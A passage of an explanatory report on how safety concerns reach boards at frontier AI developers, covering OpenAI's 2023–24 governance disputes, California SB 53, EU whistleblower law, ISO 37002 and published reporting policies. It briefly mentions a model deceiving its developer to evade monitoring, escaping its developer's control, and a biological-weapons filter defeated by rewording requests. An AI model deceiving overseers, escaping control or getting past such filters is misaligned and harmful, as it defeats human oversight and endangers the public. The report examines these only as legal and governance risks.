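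Taylor cited these findings against Toner, but they don't contradict her. Toner also said that the directors had dismissed Altman because they couldn't trust him. If part of their distrust came from inaccurate information about safety processes, then the loss of trust and the concern about safety overlap. The summary explains why the directors acted but gives an auditor almost nothing on what they had heard. It doesn't cover whether the information was accurate or whether any model skipped its review, though WilmerHale may well have looked into both, since it evaluated the issues that had come to the former board's attention.

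In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was creating an anonymous whistleblower hotline for all employees and contractors. It didn't say who would read the reports or whether the independent directors would see any of them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* later criticised OpenAI for running its whistleblowing channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

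### Aschenbrenner's memo to directors

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to protect its models and algorithms from foreign spies. After a major security incident, he shared it with members of the board. In a June 2024 podcast interview, reported in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said human resources gave him a formal warning for sending the memo to directors. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, human resources also told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

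OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to NDTV, he said the company cited the security memo and a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers. OpenAI alleged that the document contained sensitive information, which he denies. The company has also said that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal. Only Aschenbrenner has given a public account of the warning.

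If he is right, his concern reached people who could act on it. He said he had heard that directors then pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, and that the leaders were unhappy with him for telling the board. An auditor who checked only whether the concern reached the board would have called this a success and missed the alleged retaliation.

OpenAI's files could settle much of the dispute. The warning letter should show whether the company objected to the memo's content, to its recipients or to something else. An auditor could find out whether other researchers had shared similar documents with outsiders and what happened to those researchers. Even if the leak alone explains the dismissal, a formal warning for writing to directors would discourage anyone who heard about it from doing the same.

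### Leike's departure and the new committee

Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI under human control. Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed in reply that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Leike's posts are his own account of the disagreement, but together with Altman's reply they indicate that management had heard his objections. They don't show whether those objections ever reached the board.

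Sutskever left the same week, and many people took the two departures as a joint protest. He later testified that he had a new idea better suited to a new company, so his resignation is poor evidence that a warning was ignored.

OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team and later that month announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. Altman was one of the four directors leading the committee, so an employee who doubted what he had told the board about a safety review would have had to raise this with a committee he sat on. OpenAI removed this problem in September 2024, when it made the committee an independent body of the board, without Altman and with the power to delay a release. Campbell testified about a different worry, that the directors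 who joined after the crisis had less safety experience than those they replaced.

### The Right to Warn letter

The employees who published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024 did not think internal channels were enough. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding pay they had already earned.
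- It would set up a verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It would support open criticism, and let current and former staff take their concerns to those bodies or to the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that he wanted the company's staff to be able to get a concern addressed without having to trust the company alone to deal with it. Another signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked almost $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an exit agreement that barred criticism, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right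 On Its First Try* (2026). The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, SiliconANGLE reported in *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new committee. These met part of the second principle, but a company hotline doesn't send concerns to a regulator or an outside expert. The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would have to judge whether the other routes had failed, and the company couldn't take back confidential information once it was public. A company that rejects the principle for these reasons has even more need for an internal route that staff trust.

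### What an auditor could have found in mid-2023

By the summer of 2023 OpenAI's directors had already learned about some safety matters by accident. The last row below dates from that autumn.

| What directors learned | How it reached them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT had launched | Twitter | Toner's account |
| Two additions to GPT-4 lacked approval | Toner asked for proof | Press report |
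| GPT-4 was in use in India without review | An employee stopped a director in a hallway | Press report for the route; sworn testimony for the missing review |
| OpenAI's security was weak | Aschenbrenner sent his memo to directors | His account |
| Altman had misled colleagues, including about a safety review | Sutskever's disappearing email | Sworn |

An auditor could have started by asking how an engineer could warn an independent director without going through Altman or anyone who reported to him. OpenAI presented its hotline as new in March 2024, so there was probably no official way to do this in mid-2023. Staff could still approach a director in person, but they had to know one and be willing to take the risk.

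The auditor could then have checked what the directors were being told by listing every safety approval that management had reported to the board over the previous year and asking the Deployment Safety Board for its record of each one. If Hagey's report is right, checking just the three additions to GPT-4 would have revealed two missing approvals. Toner found these herself, but only because she thought to ask. The directors had no regular way to verify what Altman told them. Comparing releases with approvals might also have revealed the test in India, though perhaps not from OpenAI's files alone, since Microsoft ran it.

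An audit would have shown that the board depended on its chief executive, Altman, for information about safeguards he was responsible for. It would not have shown that a model was dangerous or that he meant to mislead anyone. Because Altman and Brockman both sat on the board, the auditor would have needed to give the report to the independent directors first. With it should have come two fairly easy recommendations: that staff be given a way to write to those directors directly, and that the safety board send them its records without going through management.

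## Legal duties on internal channels in California and the European Union

In 2023 OpenAI's staff probably had no official way to warn an independent director about a safety problem. California now requires the largest AI developers to give some of their staff an anonymous channel and to share the reports with directors. In the European Union, any company with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel. An auditor can check most of these duties with a yes-or-no test, often against a deadline. But a developer could comply with all of them and still lose an urgent warning.

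### Who is covered in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to two tiers of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights and must not retaliate against them for protected reports, but only large ones must provide an anonymous channel.

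SB 53 may not cover some well-known companies. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, xAI and OpenAI were the only companies publicly known to be frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large. A new training run or a rise in revenue can change a company's tier, so the auditor needs current figures for training compute and revenue.

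A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, causing death, injury or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
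- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

It isn't clear how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI says it could cover anyone who works on information security, since theft of model weights counts as an incident, or only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. Until then, the auditor can ask the company whom it treats as covered and compare the answer with the organisation chart. If the company leaves out someone who tests models for biological-weapons risks, it has read the definition too narrowly on any sensible reading.

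The company's notices to staff may help the auditor establish which employees the company considers covered. A developer can either display a notice of rights in every workplace at all times, with equivalent notice to new staff and, periodically, to remote staff, or write to every covered employee at least once a year and get an acknowledgement from each. A company that chooses the annual letter must already have a list of covered employees, and the auditor can check the acknowledgements against it.

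### What staff can report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to cause the harm in one of three ways:

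- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The California Legislature excluded lawful activity by the federal government and information that is publicly available in a similar form. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

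These limits leave out some serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths is too small to qualify, and that a model that might kill hundreds of people at different times and in different ways might not qualify either, because the deaths wouldn't arise from one incident. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out isn't covered, however large.

The other ground for reporting, a violation of the law, is useful when the danger itself is hard to show. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the authorities or to someone at the company with power to deal with it. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published safety framework and forbids materially misleading statements about it. A researcher who thinks a test is too weak may be unable to show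 that 50 people could die, but may be able to show that the company promised a stronger test. An auditor should check whether the people who sort reports compare each one with the framework before deciding that it raises no legal issue.

### The criticism of SB 53 and the reply

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that amendments made between 2 and 5 September had removed protection for most of these people, although the governor's expert panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the late changes also removed protection for outside evaluators. A non-disclosure agreement may therefore prevent an evaluator who finds a serious danger from warning a regulator, or even the developer's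 board.

Critics also object to the threshold. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, called it arbitrary and hard to prove, and expected companies to use its wording to defeat valid claims. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball". That overstates the difficulty, since the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. But an engineer can rarely estimate how many people a weak safeguard might kill, and employees who are unsure whether they are protected may well say nothing.

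SB 53 protects covered employees who report risks before harm occurs, though the San Francisco Public Press wrongly listed it as offering no such protection. What these employees can report depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is about harm that hasn't happened yet. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do involve harm that has already happened, but the list of incidents only determines which employees are covered.

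Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that AI companies had worried about exposing trade secrets, and that if too many people were protected, more of them would use the protection unfairly. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, stressed that it protects people who report dangerous practices even when those practices are legal. The Institute for Law & AI also sees some benefit in the narrow scope, because staff in safety roles are best placed to judge a risk.

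The trade-secrets argument is fairly weak for internal reports, because they don't leave the company. Reports to the state's Attorney General are exempt from public-records requests, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press. A developer could therefore open its internal channel to all staff and contractors with little risk to its secrets, and an auditor can reasonably ask a developer that hasn't done so to explain why.

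### What the anonymous channel must do

California law requires a large developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously, but the Legislature didn't define "reasonable". The Institute for Law & AI warns that staff may avoid a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report.

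Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how the investigation stands and what it has done in response. This applies even if the report was anonymous, so a one-way web form isn't enough. The auditor can take each report that was open for more than a month and look for a dated update. Sending "Still under review" six months in a row arguably meets the duty to report on status, but the auditor should ask what the investigator did in those months.

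At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. The law refers to the disclosures themselves, so a slide showing only the number of reports probably isn't enough. The auditor should compare what the directors received with what the employee wrote.

If a covered employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with the person accused, but this exemption doesn't forbid sharing it. An auditor should therefore check who received the report, including any assistant or company secretary who handles the accused person's documents.

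An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report. A developer can fix both problems in its own policy by protecting everyone who reports in good faith and forbidding attempts to identify them.

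Some reports also trigger a separate deadline for notifying authorities. A frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company "discovers" an incident when an engineer reports it or when a manager confirms it. It is safer to count from the engineer's report, and an auditor should check that the channel takes no more than a day to get an urgent report to whoever makes these notifications.

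### Remedies in California

An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that reporting was probably a contributing factor. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, has to consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Luskin notes that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or compensatory damages, although the Institute for Law & AI expects damages to be available.

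California can fine a company up to $10,000 for breaking SB 53's whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law. The larger penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish or send required documents, makes misleading statements, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. Failing to run an anonymous channel isn't on that list, but a developer that describes the channel in its framework and doesn't run it as described has probably broken the framework and could face the larger penalty.

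From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish yearly figures on reports from covered employees, with identifying details removed. The figures should show whether staff are reporting concerns outside their companies, though probably not which companies they work for.

### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, public health and data protection. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules without breaking them. Reporters need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true and within the directive's scope, and they keep their protection even if an investigation later finds no breach.

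In the European Union, private companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. The count applies to each legal entity, so an auditor should first check how many workers the developer's European subsidiary has. The company must name an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. It must also acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If it never sends an acknowledgement, the three months start when the seven days end.

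The directive defines feedback as information about the action the company has taken or plans to take, and the grounds for it. A message that only announces the case is closed therefore does not count as feedback, even if it arrives on time. The company doesn't have to finish its investigation within three months, because it can meet the deadline by explaining what it plans to do.

Only authorised staff may learn the reporter's identity, or anything from which someone could work it out, unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case. A developer that also has to follow SB 53 could break this rule if it sends its directors the full text of a report from Paris along with the quarterly papers for California, because the details may reveal who wrote it. An auditor should check that someone removes identifying details first, and that the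 edited version still conveys the technical warning.

Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports. A person who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection from retaliation as someone who reports by name, if the report met the usual conditions.

Staff can go straight to a national authority without using the internal channel first. The authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. The directive also protects people who go public if they have already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. They can go public at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little.

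In the European Union, a whistleblower who goes to court need only show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did. In California, the employee must first show a connection between the report and the harm.

These duties apply to companies through national law, because a directive instructs governments to legislate. In their guide for whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 European Commission report that found shortcomings in several countries' laws, including in their protection against retaliation. An auditor in Dublin has to test the developer against Irish law, using the directive to spot what that law may be missing.

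### The AI Act and the August 2026 date

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Before Article 87 took effect, the directive covered a report about an AI problem only if the problem fell under another area of law it listed, such as product safety or data protection.

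This protection began on 2 August 2026. Amendments to the AI Act had come into force on 27 July. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that they gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems but left the dates they didn't mention unchanged. The amended text, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, doesn't list Article 87 among the exceptions to the August date.

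Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a general-purpose model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, in breach of Article 55 of the AI Act. They are less sure about dangers from a model the company uses only internally. They expected some countries to be slow to update their laws, so an auditor should check whether the relevant national law now covers the Act.

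The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, has its own reporting tool for people who work with those providers. The chairs and vice-chairs of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had recommended such a dedicated channel. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. People can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

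Koivula and Koch thought national authorities would probably offer the strongest protection. But the directive gives the same protection to people who report to the relevant EU bodies, so the AI Office looks like a reasonable choice for a concern about a frontier model.

The EU's AI Office can also act on the reports it receives. Since 2 August it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrections, and it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law, though Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert to help it understand reports of such dangers.

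### The duties side by side

| Duty | California (SB 53) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must provide a channel | Large frontier developers | Private companies with 50 or more workers |
| Who must be able to use it | Covered employees | All the company's workers; access for contractors is optional |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Breaches of EU law in listed areas and of the AI Act |
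| Anonymous reports | The company must accept them | Each country decides |
| Acknowledgement | No deadline | 7 days |
| News for the reporter | Monthly | Within 3 months of acknowledgement |
| Who handles the report | Not specified | An impartial person or department |
| Telling the board | Quarterly, except anyone accused | Not required |
| Keeping the name secret | No detailed rule | Authorised staff only, with narrow exceptions |
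| Record of each report | Not specified | Required |
| Protected outside routes | Attorney General or a federal authority | National authorities and EU bodies; the public in some cases |

A developer that operates in both places could adopt the stricter rule in each row, which would give it a better procedure than either law requires but might still be too slow. If an engineer submits a report on 2 January about a model due for release on the 20th, the company has until 9 January to acknowledge it under the EU rules and, if it uses all that time, until 9 April to give feedback. In California the first monthly update is due in early February. If the company shared its first-quarter reports with directors on 1 January, on a literal reading it could wait until 30 June to share the next ones.

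The company could meet all these deadlines without anyone considering the warning before the release. An auditor should therefore report legal compliance separately from whether the escalation path works, and compare how long each concern took to handle with the time available before the related decision.

### New York and the federal proposals

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the state relies on its existing whistleblower law, which protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI considers New York's protection broader than California's because it extends to contractors, doesn't require a violation of the law, and covers a danger of significant harm to even one person.

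No comparable federal law covers AI staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report certain kinds of fraud at listed companies, so a report about a dangerous model would qualify only if someone had also misled investors about it. Senator Charles Grassley proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As Luskin describes it, the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report, in good faith, a possible AI security vulnerability or violation. They wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken a law, and the bill would set no minimum number of deaths for a report to qualify.

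Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Before relying on a summary of federal law, an auditor should also check the status of the whistleblower amendment proposed for the annual defence bill and of the Great American AI Act.

Federal action could also weaken the state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal SB 53 by itself, but SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A developer that works for the military may have such a contract, so the auditor should ask whether the company relies on one to limit what staff can report.

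### A contractor reports a weak safeguard

Suppose a staffing agency places a contractor with a large frontier developer to test a filter meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. The contractor finds that simply rewording a request gets past the filter and tells a manager at the developer. No law sets a standard for such filters. The developer ends the contract the following week.

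In California the contractor probably has no protection, because SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law cover only employees. A contractor who had worked full time for the developer for a long period could argue in court that they were really an employee. An employee doing the same job would be in a much better position, because testing this filter almost certainly counts as addressing the risk of a critical safety incident, and a biological weapon could easily kill more than 50 people. The employee would still need reasonable cause to believe that the weak filter created a specific and substantial danger.

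The EU directive covers contractors and people who work under a contractor's supervision, but this contractor must have reported a breach. The directive doesn't protect them if they believed that the filter broke no rule and didn't undermine the purpose of one. They may well have had reasonable grounds to believe it was a breach, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. If so, they would be protected even if the AI Office later decided that the filter was good enough. Their protection would be less certain if the developer used the model only internally.

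The contractor may not have had access to the developer's internal channel, since EU law lets the company decide whether to open it to contractors. If the staffing agency has 50 or more workers, it must run a channel for its own staff, and the directive allows them to report breaches at another organisation they deal with through their work. Reporting there would protect the contractor, but the warning about biological weapons would go to an agency with no power over the model. The contractor could instead report directly to a national authority or the AI Office.

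New York's law would probably protect a contractor working in the state, because it covers contractors and doesn't require a breach. If Congress passed the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it would probably protect the contractor anywhere in the United States, although a lawyer might have to argue that a weak filter is a security vulnerability.

The same report could therefore be protected in New York, possibly protected in Paris and unprotected in San Francisco. An auditor could begin by checking whether the filter broke any law. If the developer promised in its published framework that the filter would resist rewording, it may have violated SB 53, and any employee who reported that would be protected. The contractor would still be unprotected unless the developer had promised contractors protection in its policy or their contracts.

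## Checking a developer's written procedure against ISO 37002

A contractor in California who reports a weak safeguard has little legal protection, so a lot depends on what the developer has promised in its own policy. An auditor can compare that policy with ISO 37002, a whistleblowing standard from the International Organization for Standardization. The standard can fill some of the gaps left by the law. SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" process, and the EU directive sets deadlines without explaining how a company should weigh a technical warning.

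### What the standard recommends

ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021) rests on the principles of trust, impartiality and protection. A company should apply them when it receives a report, assesses it, addresses it and concludes the case. Assessment includes triage, which means sorting reports, taking any urgent precautions and deciding who should handle each one. ISO suggests weighing how likely and how severe the harm would be. Addressing a report includes protecting the person who made it and anyone accused in it.

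ISO defines wrongdoing as "action(s) or omission(s) that can cause harm". This includes risks to public health and safety, and harm that hasn't happened yet. Relying on a test too weak to reveal a dangerous ability would probably count, even if nobody broke a rule. The four stages therefore suit most safety concerns as well as fraud. The word "wrongdoing" is still awkward for an honest technical disagreement, because a researcher may not want to accuse a colleague, but ISO lets companies use a milder name, such as "raise a concern".

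The standard also defines retaliation, which it calls detrimental conduct, broadly enough to include revealing a reporter's identity and failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm to them. A company that carelessly exposed a reporter would fall short of the standard, even if nobody meant to punish the reporter.

ISO 37002 recommends that a company choose indicators, monitor them, run an internal audit programme and have management review the results. It defines effectiveness as how far an organisation has done what it planned and achieved the planned results, so publishing a policy alone doesn't show that a procedure is effective. The evidence can be qualitative, which helps at an AI developer that receives only a few safety concerns a year.

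ISO 37002 recommends practices without requiring them, and companies can't earn an accredited certificate for following it, though they can for ISO's anti-bribery standard. If a developer claims to be "ISO 37002 certified", an auditor should ask who issued the certificate and what they examined. Each company also decides what its system covers, so a developer could follow the guidelines closely for fraud and leave out model safety. The 2021 text is still current, because ISO confirmed it on 30 July 2026.

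### A checklist for two policies

An auditor can easily turn ISO 37002's four stages and its advice on measurement into questions. OpenAI's January 2026 policy needs two columns of answers, one for misconduct and one for safety concerns, because the company handles them differently. Anthropic's policy, which it released internally in February 2026 and posted in March, covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

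| Stage | Question | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: safety concern | Anthropic: RSP breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Can staff report anonymously? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Receive | When does the company acknowledge a report? | Within 2 business days | No deadline | No deadline |
| Assess | Who handles it? | An investigation team, such as Compliance or Security | Compliance, with subject experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer, by default |
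| Address | Is there a formal investigation? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Address | Does the policy forbid retaliation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conclude | When does the reporter hear back? | An update within 30 days | When the review ends | No deadline |
| Conclude | Can the reporter appeal? | No route given | No route given | No route given |
| Measure | How does the company check the channel? | Not stated | Not stated | Quarterly board updates and periodic hotline tests |

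Good answers to some questions don't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, if a procedure offers an anonymous channel but sets no deadline for handling reports, a warning about a release could go unhandled until after the release.

### OpenAI's separate route for safety concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who works for the company, including contractors. The policy defines misconduct as breaking a law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, which is far broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

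When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case, and an investigator then gathers documents and interviews people. OpenAI updates the reporter within 30 days of the report unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including those about harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

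For safety concerns, OpenAI sets neither deadline. Compliance and subject experts review whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. Compliance may conclude that this is the case, or take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance tells an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, but communicates outcomes only "to the extent appropriate".

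OpenAI has rightly given Compliance almost the same question that an escalation auditor has to answer, but the process for answering it is weak. The policy doesn't require written reasons, and it includes a check for conflicts of interest only in the steps for misconduct. The text doesn't bar Compliance from consulting the person who designed the disputed test, which is close to what the former NRC employee alleged had happened to his dissent.

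The boundary between the two routes is also hard to apply. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. Suppose an engineer reports that a team skipped a test the framework requires. If the team skipped it on purpose, the report is about misconduct and gets an acknowledgement, an investigator and an update, but it may get none of these if the team forgot. The engineer usually can't know which happened, and neither can Compliance until someone has looked into it. An auditor should ask who decides which route a report takes, and read a few reports that could have taken either.

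OpenAI says it has a separate route because evaluating a safety concern is "a high context endeavor". It wants staff to raise most concerns during research, product development and launch discussions, with people who understand the work. It also says colleagues can disagree in good faith. It wants staff who dislike a decision to ask whether it was well meant, soundly reasoned and properly debated, and if it was, disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

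This is a fair argument for using experts instead of fraud investigators. But OpenAI's policy gives a safety concern none of the protections that the NRC gives a formal dissent, such as an independent panel and an appeal. The need for context also doesn't explain the missing acknowledgement, since Compliance can confirm within two days that it has received a report about a biosecurity test without understanding the test.

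The advice to discuss concerns through normal channels is most useful where those channels already work. An employee who wasn't at a meeting can't easily judge whether a concern was properly debated there. In one passage OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns that discussion isn't resolving, and in another it lets them escalate "at any time". An auditor could ask ten employees which passage they think applies. Staff who believe they must exhaust discussion first may not escalate until after the model is released.

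The 2026 text is still a clear improvement for safety concerns. Under OpenAI's three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), a concern about a launch or the research roadmap went to the team responsible for that subject. The company decided whether to give feedback, and the policy set no deadlines.

However, the general part of OpenAI's 2026 policy omits one safeguard from the 2024 version, which prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously. Instead, OpenAI says it can't access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. That may be true, but colleagues can often guess who wrote a report from what it describes. OpenAI could restore the ban by adding one sentence.

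### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its scaling policy

Anthropic published a reporting policy in December 2025, more than a year after OpenAI did. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, described it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy covered only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider. Reports went to Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, and reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president.

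The February 2026 version keeps the same narrow subject and default recipient. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, that the update added reporting channels and aligned the text with version 3.0 of the RSP. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic also has a broader, unpublished internal policy on violations of law, company rules and its own standards.

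The narrow scope makes some questions easier to settle, because a handler can compare a report with the RSP and decide whether the company broke a commitment. Real dangers that the RSP has no rule about are harder to handle. Suppose that ten days before a model's release, a researcher finds that testers used weak prompts and so underestimated what the model can do. If the RSP promises strong prompting, the published procedure applies. If it doesn't, the researcher has to rely on the unpublished policy, and outsiders can't tell what would happen next. At OpenAI, the researcher would have a published route in either case, but it has no deadline. Even OpenAI's 30-day update for misconduct would come too late for this release.

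Under Anthropic's policy, reaching out informally doesn't count as making a report. This is reasonable, because people who are unsure whether they have seen a breach can ask without starting a formal process. Columbia's engineers might have benefited from something similar. But a question can contain the only warning anyone gives. If a researcher asks whether a shortened test is allowed, gets a reassuring answer and drops the matter, the company may have no report on file. An auditor should ask whether anyone logs these inquiries, and whether the person answering must file a report when an inquiry describes a serious danger.

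Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer by default. The officer understands the RSP and can act quickly, but often judges complaints about work they are responsible for. The exception for reports about the officer's own behaviour helps only if the person reporting recognises the conflict. A report that "the team" released a model without a required safeguard may not name the officer, even if the officer approved the release. An auditor can look for such conflicts by comparing each report with the approvals that preceded it.

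Anthropic makes stronger commitments than OpenAI to check its reporting channel. The December version promised to "measure and verify compliance" through monitoring and through internal and external reviews, which AIWI called a first among frontier developers. The February version promises quarterly board updates and periodic hotline tests. A hotline test can show that a message arrives and someone answers it, but a test message that raises no specific concern won't show whether the handler can recognise a serious technical warning.

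The two documents can also become inconsistent if one is updated without the other. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, while the reporting policy posted in March was written to match version 3.0. The changes since version 3.0 may not affect reporting, but an auditor should check that every rule, role and title the reporting policy refers to still exists.

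### What the other developers publish

Other developers publish much less. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google said that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The code offers reporting channels and protection from retaliation to employees and the extended workforce.

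Meta gives its staff a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy and summarises it in a public code of conduct. In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, Meta said it was also developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework. All such reports would eventually go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. xAI has said its employees are protected if they warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but it hasn't published a policy.

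Alibaba tells employees in its code of ethics to report to a compliance officer. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

AIWI has been pressing developers to publish their reporting procedures. One company, which The Information didn't name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter in response. A company may fear that publishing will expose it to criticism or to lawsuits over broken promises. Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing, because a reporting procedure describes who receives a complaint and by when, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published theirs without revealing anything about their models.

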